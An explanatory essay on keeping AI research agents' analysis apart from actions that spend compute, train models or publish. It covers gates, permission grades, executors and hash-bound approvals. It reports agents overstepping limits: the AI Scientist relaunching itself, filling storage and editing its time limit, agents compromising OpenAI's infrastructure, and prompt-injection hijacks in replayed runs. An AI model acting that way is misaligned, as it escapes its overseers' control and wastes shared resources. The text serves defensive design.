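# Keeping analysis apart from effectful action in automated AI research pipelines

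## What an automated research pipeline does, and which steps change something

In an automated AI research pipeline, AI models do much of the work of AI research: they propose experiments, write the code, run it, read the results and write them up. The pipeline relies on a research agent, an AI model that carries out research steps by calling tools such as a code runner, a web search or a job scheduler (the program that allocates time on a computing cluster). A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it makes it an agent by treating some of that text as commands, executing them and feeding the output back to the model. A research loop is the cycle in which the agent repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it, analyses the results and chooses the next one.

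Some of these steps only produce a conclusion, such as "this setting works better than the old one". Others spend money, occupy machines, create a new model or publish a paper. The design principle is that reaching a conclusion should not be enough to start a computing job, publish something or begin training another model. In a laboratory staffed by people, this separation takes almost no extra effort, because a researcher who likes a result still has to book the cluster and persuade a colleague. In an agent pipeline, the same process can write "this worked" and, a second later, the command that acts on it.

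### One turn of a research loop

The smallest clear example is autoresearch, a project that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It repeatedly trains a small language model, looking for a better recipe. Only three files matter. A person writes program.md, which holds plain-English instructions for the agent. The agent edits train.py, about 630 lines containing the model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop. The agent must not edit prepare.py, which handles the data and the scoring.

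Data Science Dojo breaks one turn of the loop into five steps. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training script, chooses and makes a change, then launches a training run that stops after five minutes. It then reads peak memory use and a score called val_bpb ("validation bits per byte") from the log. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, so lower is better. If the score improved, the agent saves the change to git, the version-control system, and the altered script becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the agent reverts the change. The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

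Karpathy fixed the training time so that runs would be comparable. Otherwise, a run that adds layers might train for 45 minutes and another for only ten. As a side effect, the limit caps what each run can cost.

Suppose the log shows a score of 0.993, where lower is better, and the previous best was 0.998. "The change helped" is a conclusion. Saving the change affects only the agent's private branch of the code. The conclusion leads to an effectful action one step later, when the agent issues the command to start the next run, which uses a graphics processor (GPU) based on a comparison that nobody has read. After a worse score, the agent would issue the same command with the old script. The run starts either way, and the score determines only which script it uses, which is easy to miss when deciding where to put a gate.

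Analysis is work that reads data and returns a conclusion without changing anything outside its own workspace. In autoresearch, this includes reading the log, comparing scores and thinking up the next change. Editing train.py also counts as analysis, because the edited script does nothing until something runs it. An effectful action is a step that changes something outside the analysis, such as starting a job, spending money, training a model or publishing. In autoresearch, launching the five-minute run is an effectful action.

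Autoresearch connects analysis directly to effectful action. Separating them would take three more parts: a proposal, a gate and an executor. The agent would write the proposal, a machine-readable request for an effectful action, which does nothing until it is approved. Here it might be a short file naming the version of the script to run, the machine, a five-minute limit and the reason. The proposal would then go to the gate, a point where the pipeline stops until a person or a fixed rule allows the next action. The executor, a separate service that alone holds the credentials for the GPU, would start the job, and the agent would have no command that reaches the machine.

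Something like a gate already exists in practice. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. It is unclear from the anecdote whether Claude had the credentials to deploy the fix itself. If it did, the engineer was relying on the model's habit of asking, which can fail, and not on a gate.

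The last term is approved limits, meaning bounds set in advance on budget, methods, models and time, within which an agent may act without asking each time. Autoresearch lets the agent edit only one file, forbids new software packages and changes to the scoring, and limits each run to five minutes. The agent could remove the time limit, by accident or otherwise, because the five-minute constant is in prepare.py but the code that reads it and stops the run is in train.py, which the agent may edit freely. This hardly matters for a hobby project on one GPU, but a larger system would have to enforce the time limit in the executor.

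He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoResearch Moment*, a position paper prompted by Karpathy's project, give a more formal account of the same division. They break an automated research project, A, into seven parts:

A = ⟨O, P, S, E, B, V, C⟩

O is the objective, P is the file of instructions and permissions, S is the search policy, E is the policy on what counts as evidence, B is the budget of compute and time, V is the procedure for verifying a result, and C is the rule for claiming or releasing it. In autoresearch, S is the cycle of editing, running, inspecting and reverting. On this account, automation takes over large parts of S, and people remain responsible for everything else.

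This inventory is useful, and it makes clear that permission to search (S) does not include permission to spend more (B) or to publish (C). But it lists responsibilities, and giving B its own letter doesn't make it a separate mechanism. In autoresearch, for example, the search can edit the code that applies the budget.

### Two readings of the principle

"A conclusion must not trigger an action by itself" can mean that every effectful action needs its own approval, or that actions inside approved limits may follow from analysis while anything outside them needs a fresh decision. The second reading is consistent with the principle because permission comes from the person who set the limits, and the agent's conclusion only selects among actions that person has already allowed.

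Autoresearch would not work if a person had to approve every action. Someone would have to stay up all night to approve a nearly identical five-minute run every five minutes, and by the third hour would probably have stopped reading the proposals. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would occupy some 17,000 people full time for the month. Most of those decisions presumably change nothing outside a workspace, so the real burden would be smaller, but someone would first have to identify the ones that do.

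The limits reading also has weaknesses. Bounds tend to describe actions one at a time. A hundred five-minute runs take a little over eight hours on one GPU, and nobody would object to that. But if a thousand agents have the same permission, they use about 8,300 GPU-hours in a night, even though every run is within its limit. So the bounds need to cap the total as well as each action. They also cover only what their author thought of.

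A harder condition is that the loop's results must not change its limits. When autoresearch came out, freakynit, a commenter in a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, suggested raising the limits as results improved. Each time the score improved by 25% or more, the time and memory limits would go up, and a cloud platform would automatically supply larger machines. The commenter argued that human research works this way, and it does, in that good early results lead to bigger experiments, but a person looks at those results before paying for the bigger experiments. On a training script that Karpathy had already tuned well, a sudden 25% gain is more likely to be a bug than a discovery, and the rule would provide more compute either way.

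A pipeline can apply both readings to different actions. Cheap, repeated, disposable runs can proceed within approved limits. Actions that are rare, large or hard to undo are worth having a person approve each time, because the approval takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

### What can go wrong with compute, publication and training

Using compute is the most frequent effect and the easiest to underrate. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top users at $23,000. These figures cover the agents' own use of models, and the experiments they launch cost extra.

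Chance causes a less visible problem. Training scores vary a little even when nothing important changes. If an agent tries a hundred changes that all do nothing, and the scores scatter with standard deviation σ, the best of them will look about 2.5σ better than the average. A loop that keeps every new record will keep changes that were only lucky and build on them. In autoresearch, this wastes a few hours. If the same record automatically triggered a run a thousand times larger, it would waste far more compute. Compute can also go to purposes nobody chose. OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

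Publication is harder to reverse, since readers can copy, cite and build on a result within hours. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI had published deliberately, with formal versions of many of the proofs. If a pipeline posted each result as soon as its agent judged it correct, there would be fewer checks to catch such errors, and they would appear under the name of an institution that had never looked at the results.

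Training differs from the other two because the model it produces can take part in the next round of research. A flawed model may become the research agent that designs or grades the next experiments, whereas a flawed paper just stays flawed until someone corrects it. In the extreme case, an AI system could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

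Experts disagree about how far the process will go. *When AI Builds AI*, the January 2026 report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. It also warns that new data may not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. That seems a reason to have a person approve training runs before they start, whichever side is right. If warning signs might not be recognisable in advance, a pipeline that trains models without that approval would remove one of the few points at which people are certain to be looking at what it does. Autoresearch does train a model every five minutes, but this is acceptable because the models are tiny and nobody uses them.

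### Six phases of research work

Research organisations do much more than edit one file, and a fuller list of their work makes it easier to see which steps have effects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's internal use of agents, sorts the work into six phases taken from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, modelled the scheme on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The group filled the phases with more than sixty tasks from the work of frontier AI companies. It built the scheme to measure automation, so the last column below is an inference from its descriptions.

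| Phase | Work it covers | Effects outside the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | None until someone, or some program, acts on the decision |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | None |
| Build | Code and datasets | None in a private workspace; an effect once the code enters a shared system |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Nearly all of it |
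| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | None, unless the analysis needs fresh runs |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | An effect when the text leaves the team |

Compute and training both fall under Run, and publication falls under Communicate. The phases overlap, so it isn't enough to put a gate in front of those two and leave the other four alone. In autoresearch, keeping or reverting a change is a small case of deciding "what to continue", so the agent makes about a hundred Decide judgments a night while running experiments. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. These are large decisions, and people hand the smaller ones to the agent along with the task.

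### How much research agents now do

In that September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI notes that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the same months.

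Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. There are also too many agents running for people to watch each one. In October, agent runtime averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once.

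Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (little or no human involvement). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. More than 90% of the work reached level 3, "collaborates", or higher, and none reached level 5.

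A company's model grading its own contribution is weak evidence for the exact figure of 26%, but a rise from under 1% in six months is too steep to be only an effect of the grading. Outside evidence also supports the rise. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged AI assistance the likely cause of most of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning.

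The level-4 definition has a gap in how it separates analysis from action. The person approves the outputs, but the definition leaves open who approves the jobs the agent starts to produce them. An engineer can properly accept a finished repair without learning that it took forty runs on a shared cluster.

The same gap appears in the work OpenAI's agents do best. Epoch AI's category of monitoring runs includes watching them, catching problems as they emerge and restoring runs to a healthy trajectory. Watching a run is analysis, but restoring it is an effectful action on what may be the organization's most expensive computation. It means stopping the job, going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights from earlier in training), changing a setting and starting again. If OpenAI's 79% covers the same category, it includes both watching and restoring, and a researcher who asks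 an agent to watch a run overnight may, without realizing it, have given the agent permission to restart it.

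## Listing every action the system can take and deciding which need permission

A loosely worded task, such as watching a run overnight, can imply permissions that nobody wrote down. Making these permissions explicit for a whole pipeline requires first listing everything the system can do, including actions nobody intends it to take, and then deciding which actions need permission.

### Drawing up the list

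The agent's tools are the natural starting point because each has a name and a description, but a list of tools alone leaves out many actions. A tool that runs Python code is a single entry, but it lets the agent do anything the account running the code can do. So the list also has to cover the credentials that account can read, the folders it can write to and the network addresses it can reach. If a key to the cluster is in a home folder that analysis code can open, "submit a cluster job" belongs on the list, even if no tool uses that key.

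An agent's calls to its model are network actions, because each prompt sends whatever the agent has just read to the organisation that hosts the model. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where coding agents build and run scientific computations on shared clusters. The platform's public service sends prompts first to open-weight models on research clouds, and to a commercial provider only when all of those fail. A team with unpublished data would want to include that fallback in its list of actions, because it could send the data to a commercial provider without anyone deciding to do so at the time.

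Toolmakers' labels only partly help in deciding which actions need permission. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets toolmakers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, graded 536 MCP tools by how reversible their effects are. Their grades disagreed with the toolmakers' hints for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two, about a quarter. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent proceed without the approval that the researchers' grade required.

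### Four questions and four grades

Each entry on the list then needs answers to four questions: what the action costs, whether anyone can undo it, who outside the pipeline it affects, and whether it changes what later agents do.

Cost covers money, machine time and disk space, and it should include the cost of repeating the action a thousand times.

Having backups is a weak reason to let an agent edit a shared dataset freely. Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted can put it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or used the changed version. Even then, restoring a backup can do damage. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions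 removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits touched the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

The system's actions can affect people outside the pipeline, including colleagues waiting for the same machines, readers of a published result and the operators of any website the agent queries.

The question about later agents matters most in research loops, where one agent's output is often the next one's input. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agent actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating sub-agents. It records how hard the action is to reverse for most classes, but labels creating sub-agents or granting them credentials "amplifying". Research pipelines have less obvious examples. If the agent in autoresearch could edit its own instructions, one careless line would affect every later night's work.

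The answers sort the actions into four grades:

- **Free:** the action costs almost nothing and changes nothing outside the agent's workspace.
- **Free within limits:** each action is small, and something the agent cannot edit enforces a cap on the total.
- **Needs approval:** the action is expensive, hard to undo, visible outside or able to shape what later agents do.
- **Never:** no approval inside the pipeline can release the action. This grade is for changes to the permissions themselves, which a person makes by hand.

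Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a default policy. An agent may freely perform actions that have no effect, and may perform restorable ones if it notifies someone afterwards. If a further step can compensate for an action at a known cost, the agent asks first or draws on a budget approved in advance. It asks every time before an action that is hard to recover from. It never takes irreversible actions on its own, but a person may authorise them, so this class belongs under "needs approval" here.

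Reversibility alone isn't enough to classify computing jobs, because nobody can recover a used GPU-hour. A five-minute run is as irreversible as a three-month one, and only the question about cost distinguishes them. Waghmare and Sufi likewise don't offer reversibility as a replacement for judging severity.

The order in which a program applies the grades also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sending whatever remains to a person. If the agent can write to the workspace without approval and someone has carelessly stored the gate's rules there, a prohibition on editing those rules still stops the agent because the program checks it first. An action that nobody listed matches neither set, so it goes to a person, which is the right default.

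First-draft ratings are likely to be too lenient. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and settled on a rating for 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. This is weak evidence about which ratings were right, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. But it shows how much ratings depend on unstated assumptions, such as whether anyone outside will notice a change. Writing the reason beside each rating lets the next reviewer see which assumption to dispute.

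### Actions that look like analysis

The actions that cause trouble look harmless from the agent's side. A good way to find them is to trace each output to the first person or program that reads it and check whether that reader acts on it.

Analysis code can take the widest range of actions. A script that draws a chart can also start other programs, which can keep running after the script ends. If the script runs under an account with a scheduler token, it can also submit jobs. Checking the agent's stated purpose ("plot the loss curves") gives no protection, because the operating system gives a plotting script the same permissions as any other script. The team can classify such code as analysis only if it runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with no credentials and with limits on processes, disk use and running time.

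Writing a file can trigger other actions. Some clusters have a folder that the scheduler checks every minute, and it runs any job description it finds there. An agent that writes a 20-line text file to that folder has submitted a job, even though it used only its file-writing tool. Similarly, code repositories often have a server that runs tests, sometimes on GPUs, whenever someone uploads a change.

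A web query sends data out as well as bringing it in. An agent that searches for "attention variant with 4% lower loss at 1 billion parameters" reveals an unpublished result to the search company, and a web address can carry whole lines of a private file. To test how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs against different approval rules. Some of the runs included planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to one particular action. A rule based on reading versus writing would have paused 18 of those actions. A stricter rule, which also paused outgoing web requests once the agent had read data, would have caught the other 11 too, while adding nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what an agent would have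 tried after a refusal.

Finally, changing a label can put a model into service. Teams often keep trained models in a registry, a catalogue where each version can carry a tag such as "production" or "best", and other programs load whichever version has the tag. An agent that compares two models and moves the tag to the better one may therefore switch users to a different model within a minute, even though the change looks like recording a conclusion. If research agents load the tagged model too, the agent has also chosen which model does the next round of research.

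### The AI Scientist in 2024

The best-known case of analysis code doing more than analysis comes from the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024 with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system generated ideas for machine-learning papers, tested them and wrote them up, at about $15 a paper. For each topic, a person supplied a small working experiment as a template, in a file called experiment.py. The agent edited that file, and a separate program, the harness, ran it and returned the results.

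Permission to edit the experiment file amounted to permission to run any code, because the harness ran whatever the file contained without anyone reading it first. This is easy to miss on a list of tools, where "edit the experiment file" looks like analysis.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run, the agent added a system call that made the script relaunch itself. Each copy launched another, and the Python processes multiplied until a person had to step in. In another run, the agent changed the script to save a checkpoint at every update step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. If each checkpoint were 400 megabytes, about right for a model with 100 million parameters, 2,500 steps would fill a terabyte, and many training runs have tens of thousands of steps. The paper also reports that when experiments ran past their time limit, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code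 to extend the limit, in one case from two hours to four, instead of making the experiment faster. The agent also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

In its announcement, Sakana AI described the agent as "modifying and launching its own execution script", and the paper noted that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has implications for AI safety. Many readers saw this as an early case of an AI system seeking resources and evading control.

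A commenter in an online discussion compared the published screenshots with the released code and disagreed, arguing that the agent had edited the experiment it was asked to change, not the harness that ran it. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, which the agent cannot edit. The screenshot shows a change to timing code that resembles the experiment templates, so an earlier version probably kept a limit in those templates. The released prompts did not mention a time limit or instruct the agent to leave one alone. The prompt may also explain the relaunch. It stated that "we will run" a certain command after each change and required, in capital letters, that the change use this command format, so the agent may have concluded that it was supposed to add the command. On this account, the terabyte of checkpoints was wasted storage.

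The commenter was partly guessing, since the code behind the screenshots is not public. But Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, supported the central point in an interview with The Stack, a technology news site. Lu said the developers had never told the model about the two-hour limit in its prompts, and that it "wasn't aware of the constraints we set on it". Deliberate evasion is therefore a poor description of what happened. Lu also said the attempts to extend the limit were unsuccessful, which suggests that the enforced limit was somewhere the agent could not reach.

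For someone designing a pipeline, the two readings differ less than one would expect from the argument about them. If the agent was evading a constraint, the constraint has to sit outside anything the agent can edit, and someone should investigate each attempt to change it. If the agent was innocently editing its own experiment, the fault was in the list of actions, because someone had put a limit in an editable file, as in autoresearch, where it couldn't bind the agent. In that case, an easy improvement is to state the limits in the prompt and make clear which program runs what, which would probably have prevented most of the trouble in 2024. This wouldn't stop an agent that understood the limit and wanted more time, so the harness still has to enforce the limit.

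The developers drew a similar conclusion at the time. They admitted that the code had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommended running it in a container, restricting internet access to Semantic Scholar (the service it used to look up papers) and capping storage. They also mentioned a benefit of the loose setup. They had forgotten to create the output folder in one template, and the system corrected the error in every run that produced a paper. This is a fair argument for letting the system make small repairs inside the workspace without permission.

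The developers later described the isolation differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, quotes them as saying that the agent ran its code "within a controlled sandbox" on a two-hour budget. Perhaps they ran the whole program inside an outer container that the released code did not include. Even so, processes multiplied out of control and checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte, so whatever surrounded the agent did not tightly limit either. The word "sandbox" is too vague to be useful on a list of safeguards. The entry should name what the sandbox restricts (processes, disk, network, time) and give the limit for each.

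Isolation has become more important as the system has developed. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) replaced the human-written templates with a tree search, in which the system writes many variants of the code and builds on the most promising. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the system both with and without templates. A person who writes a template can know whether that starting file contains a limit. When there is no template, the agent writes the entire script, so the only dependable limits are those imposed from outside it.

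### Approving each submission or approving the plan

Two systems from 2026 show how differently a team can place the gate once it has a list.

In PegasusAI Studio, the platform that Thareja and colleagues built, submitting a workflow (a set of linked computing jobs) always requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. The agent can read logs, events and documentation, and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders, without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder requires confirmation because it contains the shell profile and the agent's own configuration, and an edit to either could change what the agent is allowed to do.

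In one of their case studies, an agent had rebuilt the computation behind the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the black hole M87, and its first two runs failed. Because the agent could read the logs without asking anyone, it quickly found that three of the four software images the jobs needed were missing. With the user's approval, it rebuilt them and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed two prompts. Requiring approval added little work because there was so little to approve.

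The credential is the weak point because every process in the user's session, including the agent, runs with the user's own scheduler token. This makes each job traceable to a person and stops the agent from exceeding that person's rights, but the agent has all of those rights. The gate depends on the coding agent's built-in permission prompts, and a shell command that starts a Python script that calls the scheduler might well pass as routine. Closing that gap would require an executor.

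Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans, puts its "commitment gate" earlier, between planning and execution (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*). Before the gate, the agent searches the literature, compares methods and drafts a plan, while the system checks that the necessary data exist. In the paper's running example, a user wants to predict a behavioural score from brain connectivity. If the file that assigns people to training and test groups is missing, the gate sends the plan back and lists the permitted next steps: find the file, choose another kind of analysis or stop.

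Who decides at the gate depends on the mode:

| Mode | Who decides | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | The researcher | Approve, modify or reject |
| Bounded autonomous | A critic or supervisor program, under a policy declared in advance | Approve, approve with warnings, revise, block or terminate |
| Benchmark | Nobody, if the operators switch human approval off | The automatic checks still run |

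The autonomous mode has a gate only in a loose sense, because its critic is an AI model rather than a person or a fixed rule, and it may make the same mistakes as the planning agent. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by having the researcher define the permitted analyses, datasets and evaluation budget beforehand, and the supervisor cannot exceed them. The critic is therefore a reasonable filter within those limits, but actions outside them still need a person's approval.

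Approving a plan suits a search with many small steps. In one study, Brain Researcher allotted 116 evaluations to different ways of predicting cognitive ability from brain scans, and a researcher then chose one workflow and froze it for further testing. Under PegasusAI Studio's rule, the user would have seen 116 prompts if each candidate had been submitted separately. The difference is smaller when one submission covers a lot of work, as in a gravitational-wave study on PegasusAI Studio that ran 350 jobs at once. In either case, the approver needs to know how much computing each approval allows.

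A plan-level gate can fail because the work may not follow the plan. Brain Researcher normally leaves the computing to an outside coding agent, shell or scheduler. In a schizophrenia study, a server fault caused the system to fall back on a general-purpose coding agent, which counted every statistically significant result as support for the hypothesis, even those in the opposite direction. The automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and outputs. Chen and colleagues then added a warning for every such fallback. A list of actions should include these fallbacks because systems tend to use them when the normal checks have already failed.

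Neither team has shown that its choice of gate is the better one. Thareja and colleagues tested theirs mainly on themselves and on collaborators who already knew the software. But they sensibly won't loosen it to let any class of action run fully unattended until there is evidence that agents can carry it out without correction. To gather that evidence, the platform records what happens after each failed run and prompts the user to report whether the agent's suggestion fixed it, but they had no responses to report yet.

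### Twelve actions, graded

A hypothetical team of three has one machine with eight GPUs and an agent that tries to improve a small language model. An internal chatbot and a second agent, which labels training data, both load whichever model is tagged "current" in the registry. The figures are invented, and another team would set different ones.

| Action | Cost | Undo | Effect on others and on later agents | Grade |
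|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and scores | Almost none | Nothing to undo | None | Free |
| Edit the training script in a private branch | Almost none | Yes, from version control | None until something runs it | Free |
| Run analysis code in a sandbox | Processor time | Yes, by deleting the sandbox | None, without network or credentials | Within limits: 1 hour, 10 GB, 50 processes |
| Search the web | Almost none | No | Site operators see the query | Within limits: listed sites, before reading private data |
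| Save checkpoints | Disk space | Yes, by deleting them | A full disk stops colleagues' jobs | Within limits: 200 GB in total |
| Start a short run (1 GPU, 30 minutes) | 0.5 GPU-hours | No | Colleagues may wait briefly | Within limits: 40 GPU-hours a day in total |
| Start a full run (8 GPUs, 3 days) | 576 GPU-hours | No | Nobody else can use the machine | Needs approval |
| Restart a full run with a changed setting | Work since the last checkpoint | Partly, if older checkpoints remain | Produces a different model | Needs approval |
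| Add data to the shared training set | Almost none | Only until a model trains on it | Every later model learns from it | Needs approval |
| Move the "current" tag | Almost none | The tag, but not what the model did meanwhile | The chatbot and the labelling agent switch models | Needs approval |
| Upload a paper or model weights | Almost none | No | Anyone can copy them | Needs approval |
| Change the limits, the gate's rules or the logs | Almost none | Perhaps | Affects every later action | Never |

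An action's cost is a poor guide to its grade. The last four actions cost almost nothing, so a rule that required approval only above a certain cost would let all four run without approval.

The middle grade keeps the approvals manageable. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, even the simple read/write rule would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. Without the middle grade here, each of the 80 short runs a day that the limit allows would need separate approval. With the limits in place, the team might see a handful of requests a week, each worth a few minutes' thought.

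The limits still leave a loophole. The agent could start a short run, save a checkpoint, and start another short run that continues from it. Each run and the daily total would stay within their limits, but after a little over two weeks the agent would have used 576 GPU-hours, as much as a full training run, without anyone approving one. The agent might do this without meaning to get around the limits, since continuing from the best model so far is an obvious next step. The team could require short runs to start from scratch, or cap the GPU-hours that go into any one model and its descendants.

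Sometimes redesigning an action is easier than guarding it. If the chatbot and the labelling agent loaded the model by a fixed version number instead of a tag, moving the tag would affect nobody and could be allowed without permission. Changing the version number would need approval instead. An action can also start to need permission when nothing about the agent has changed. If a colleague writes a script that loads the newest file in the checkpoint folder, saving a checkpoint now puts a model into service. So the team has to revise the list whenever the agent gets a new tool or something new starts reading its output.

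## Turning conclusions into proposals that cannot run themselves

Once a team knows which actions need permission, its agent needs a way to request them without being able to perform them. One design has five steps. The research agent, which holds no credentials, writes a proposal. A checker, an ordinary program with no AI model, tests the proposal against fixed rules. A person then approves that exact proposal, unless it falls within approved limits. The executor carries it out. Finally, the agent reads the result as data, and any further action requires another proposal.

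### The path of one proposal

To take credentials away from the agent, the pipeline should remove its job-submission tool and run it under an account that cannot read the scheduler token, the cloud keys that programs often leave in environment variables, or the login for the model registry. The agent needs a key to call its own language model, but a small relay program can hold that key and forward the calls. The agent can still read data and write files in its workspace, including one folder for proposals. Only the checker, which cannot start a job, reads that folder.

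Suppose the agent works for the three-person team with one eight-GPU machine. Its short runs suggest that a lower learning rate helps (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights), and a full run would show whether the gain lasts. The agent writes this proposal:

| Field | Value | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Start a training run | Looks it up in the team's list of actions |
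| Requested by | research-agent-2 | Compares it with the account that wrote the file |
| Code | Commit 4f2a91c | Confirms that this version exists |
| Software image | sha256:9d07… | Rejects labels such as "latest", whose meaning can change |
| Training data | Corpus, version 12 | Confirms that the team allows training on it |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.0003, seed 17 | Tests types and ranges |
| Machine time | 8 GPUs, 72 hours in total | Works out the cost itself: 576 GPU-hours |
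| Output folder | runs/0412 | Rejects any path outside "runs" |
| Network access | None | Rejects anything else for this action |
| Restarts after a crash | 1 | Rejects more than 2 |
| Expiry | 9 December 2026, 18:00 | Rejects dates more than a week away |
| One-time number | 7c1e… | Rejects a number it has seen before |

The table has no field for the agent's reasons. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, uses a similar set of fields (actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact, and context). It leaves out the agent's reasoning because that reasoning is neither stable nor authoritative. The reasons can go in a separate note, which the approver may read and the executor ignores.

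The checker should reject any proposal that contains an unknown field, because a later program might act on a field that the checker merely skipped. A well-formed proposal can still contain a value from a source that had no authority to set it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that a schema, the formal description of the permitted fields, tests names and types but not authority. Suppose a log contains the line "approved, retry with more GPUs", and the agent copies "approved" into a status field. The word has the right type, but no approver put it there. In Santos-Grueiro's system, text from a log can be used as a file path once trusted code has validated it, but never to choose the tool or mark an approval as given.

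An approval means little if the action can change afterwards. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several products, including ChatGPT Actions, that ask for approval of a tool rather than the literal command. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the software that connects a model to its tools. They could check eight of them for this problem, and in four, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

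A hash closes this gap. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. The checker first rewrites the proposal in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and each number written in one way, because 0.0003 and 3e-4 are the same learning rate but would give different hashes. The approver's device then signs the hash:

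h = SHA-256(canonical proposal)

Before acting, the executor recomputes h from the proposal it received and stops if the result differs from the signed value. Kodathala and colleagues add an expiry time and allow each approval to cause at most one execution. In 27,108 scripted trials, their system never accepted an approval for a different action or accepted the same approval twice. Approvals without this binding could be misused in both ways every time.

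The hash protects only what the proposal specifies exactly. If the code field named the branch "main" instead of a specific commit, the agent could change the branch after approval and the hash would still match. A training script that downloads the newest version of a package when it starts has the same problem. Each field has to identify fixed content, so the example gives a commit, a hash for the software image and a version of the data.

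Approved limits can be hashed too. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person signs a "mandate" that lists the permitted actions, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Every later request carries the mandate's hash and two markers, one for whether the action is within the mandate and one for whether a person approved that specific action. The approval record then shows that a person reviewed the one full run but not the 40 short ones.

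The executor should work from its own stored copy of the proposal, so that the agent never sends the details a second time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes such a system for business software, which saves the whole request, lets the agent work on other tasks, and resumes from the saved copy after approval. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason in a structured reply. This is much more useful than silently dropping the job, because a research agent can use the reason to write a better proposal.

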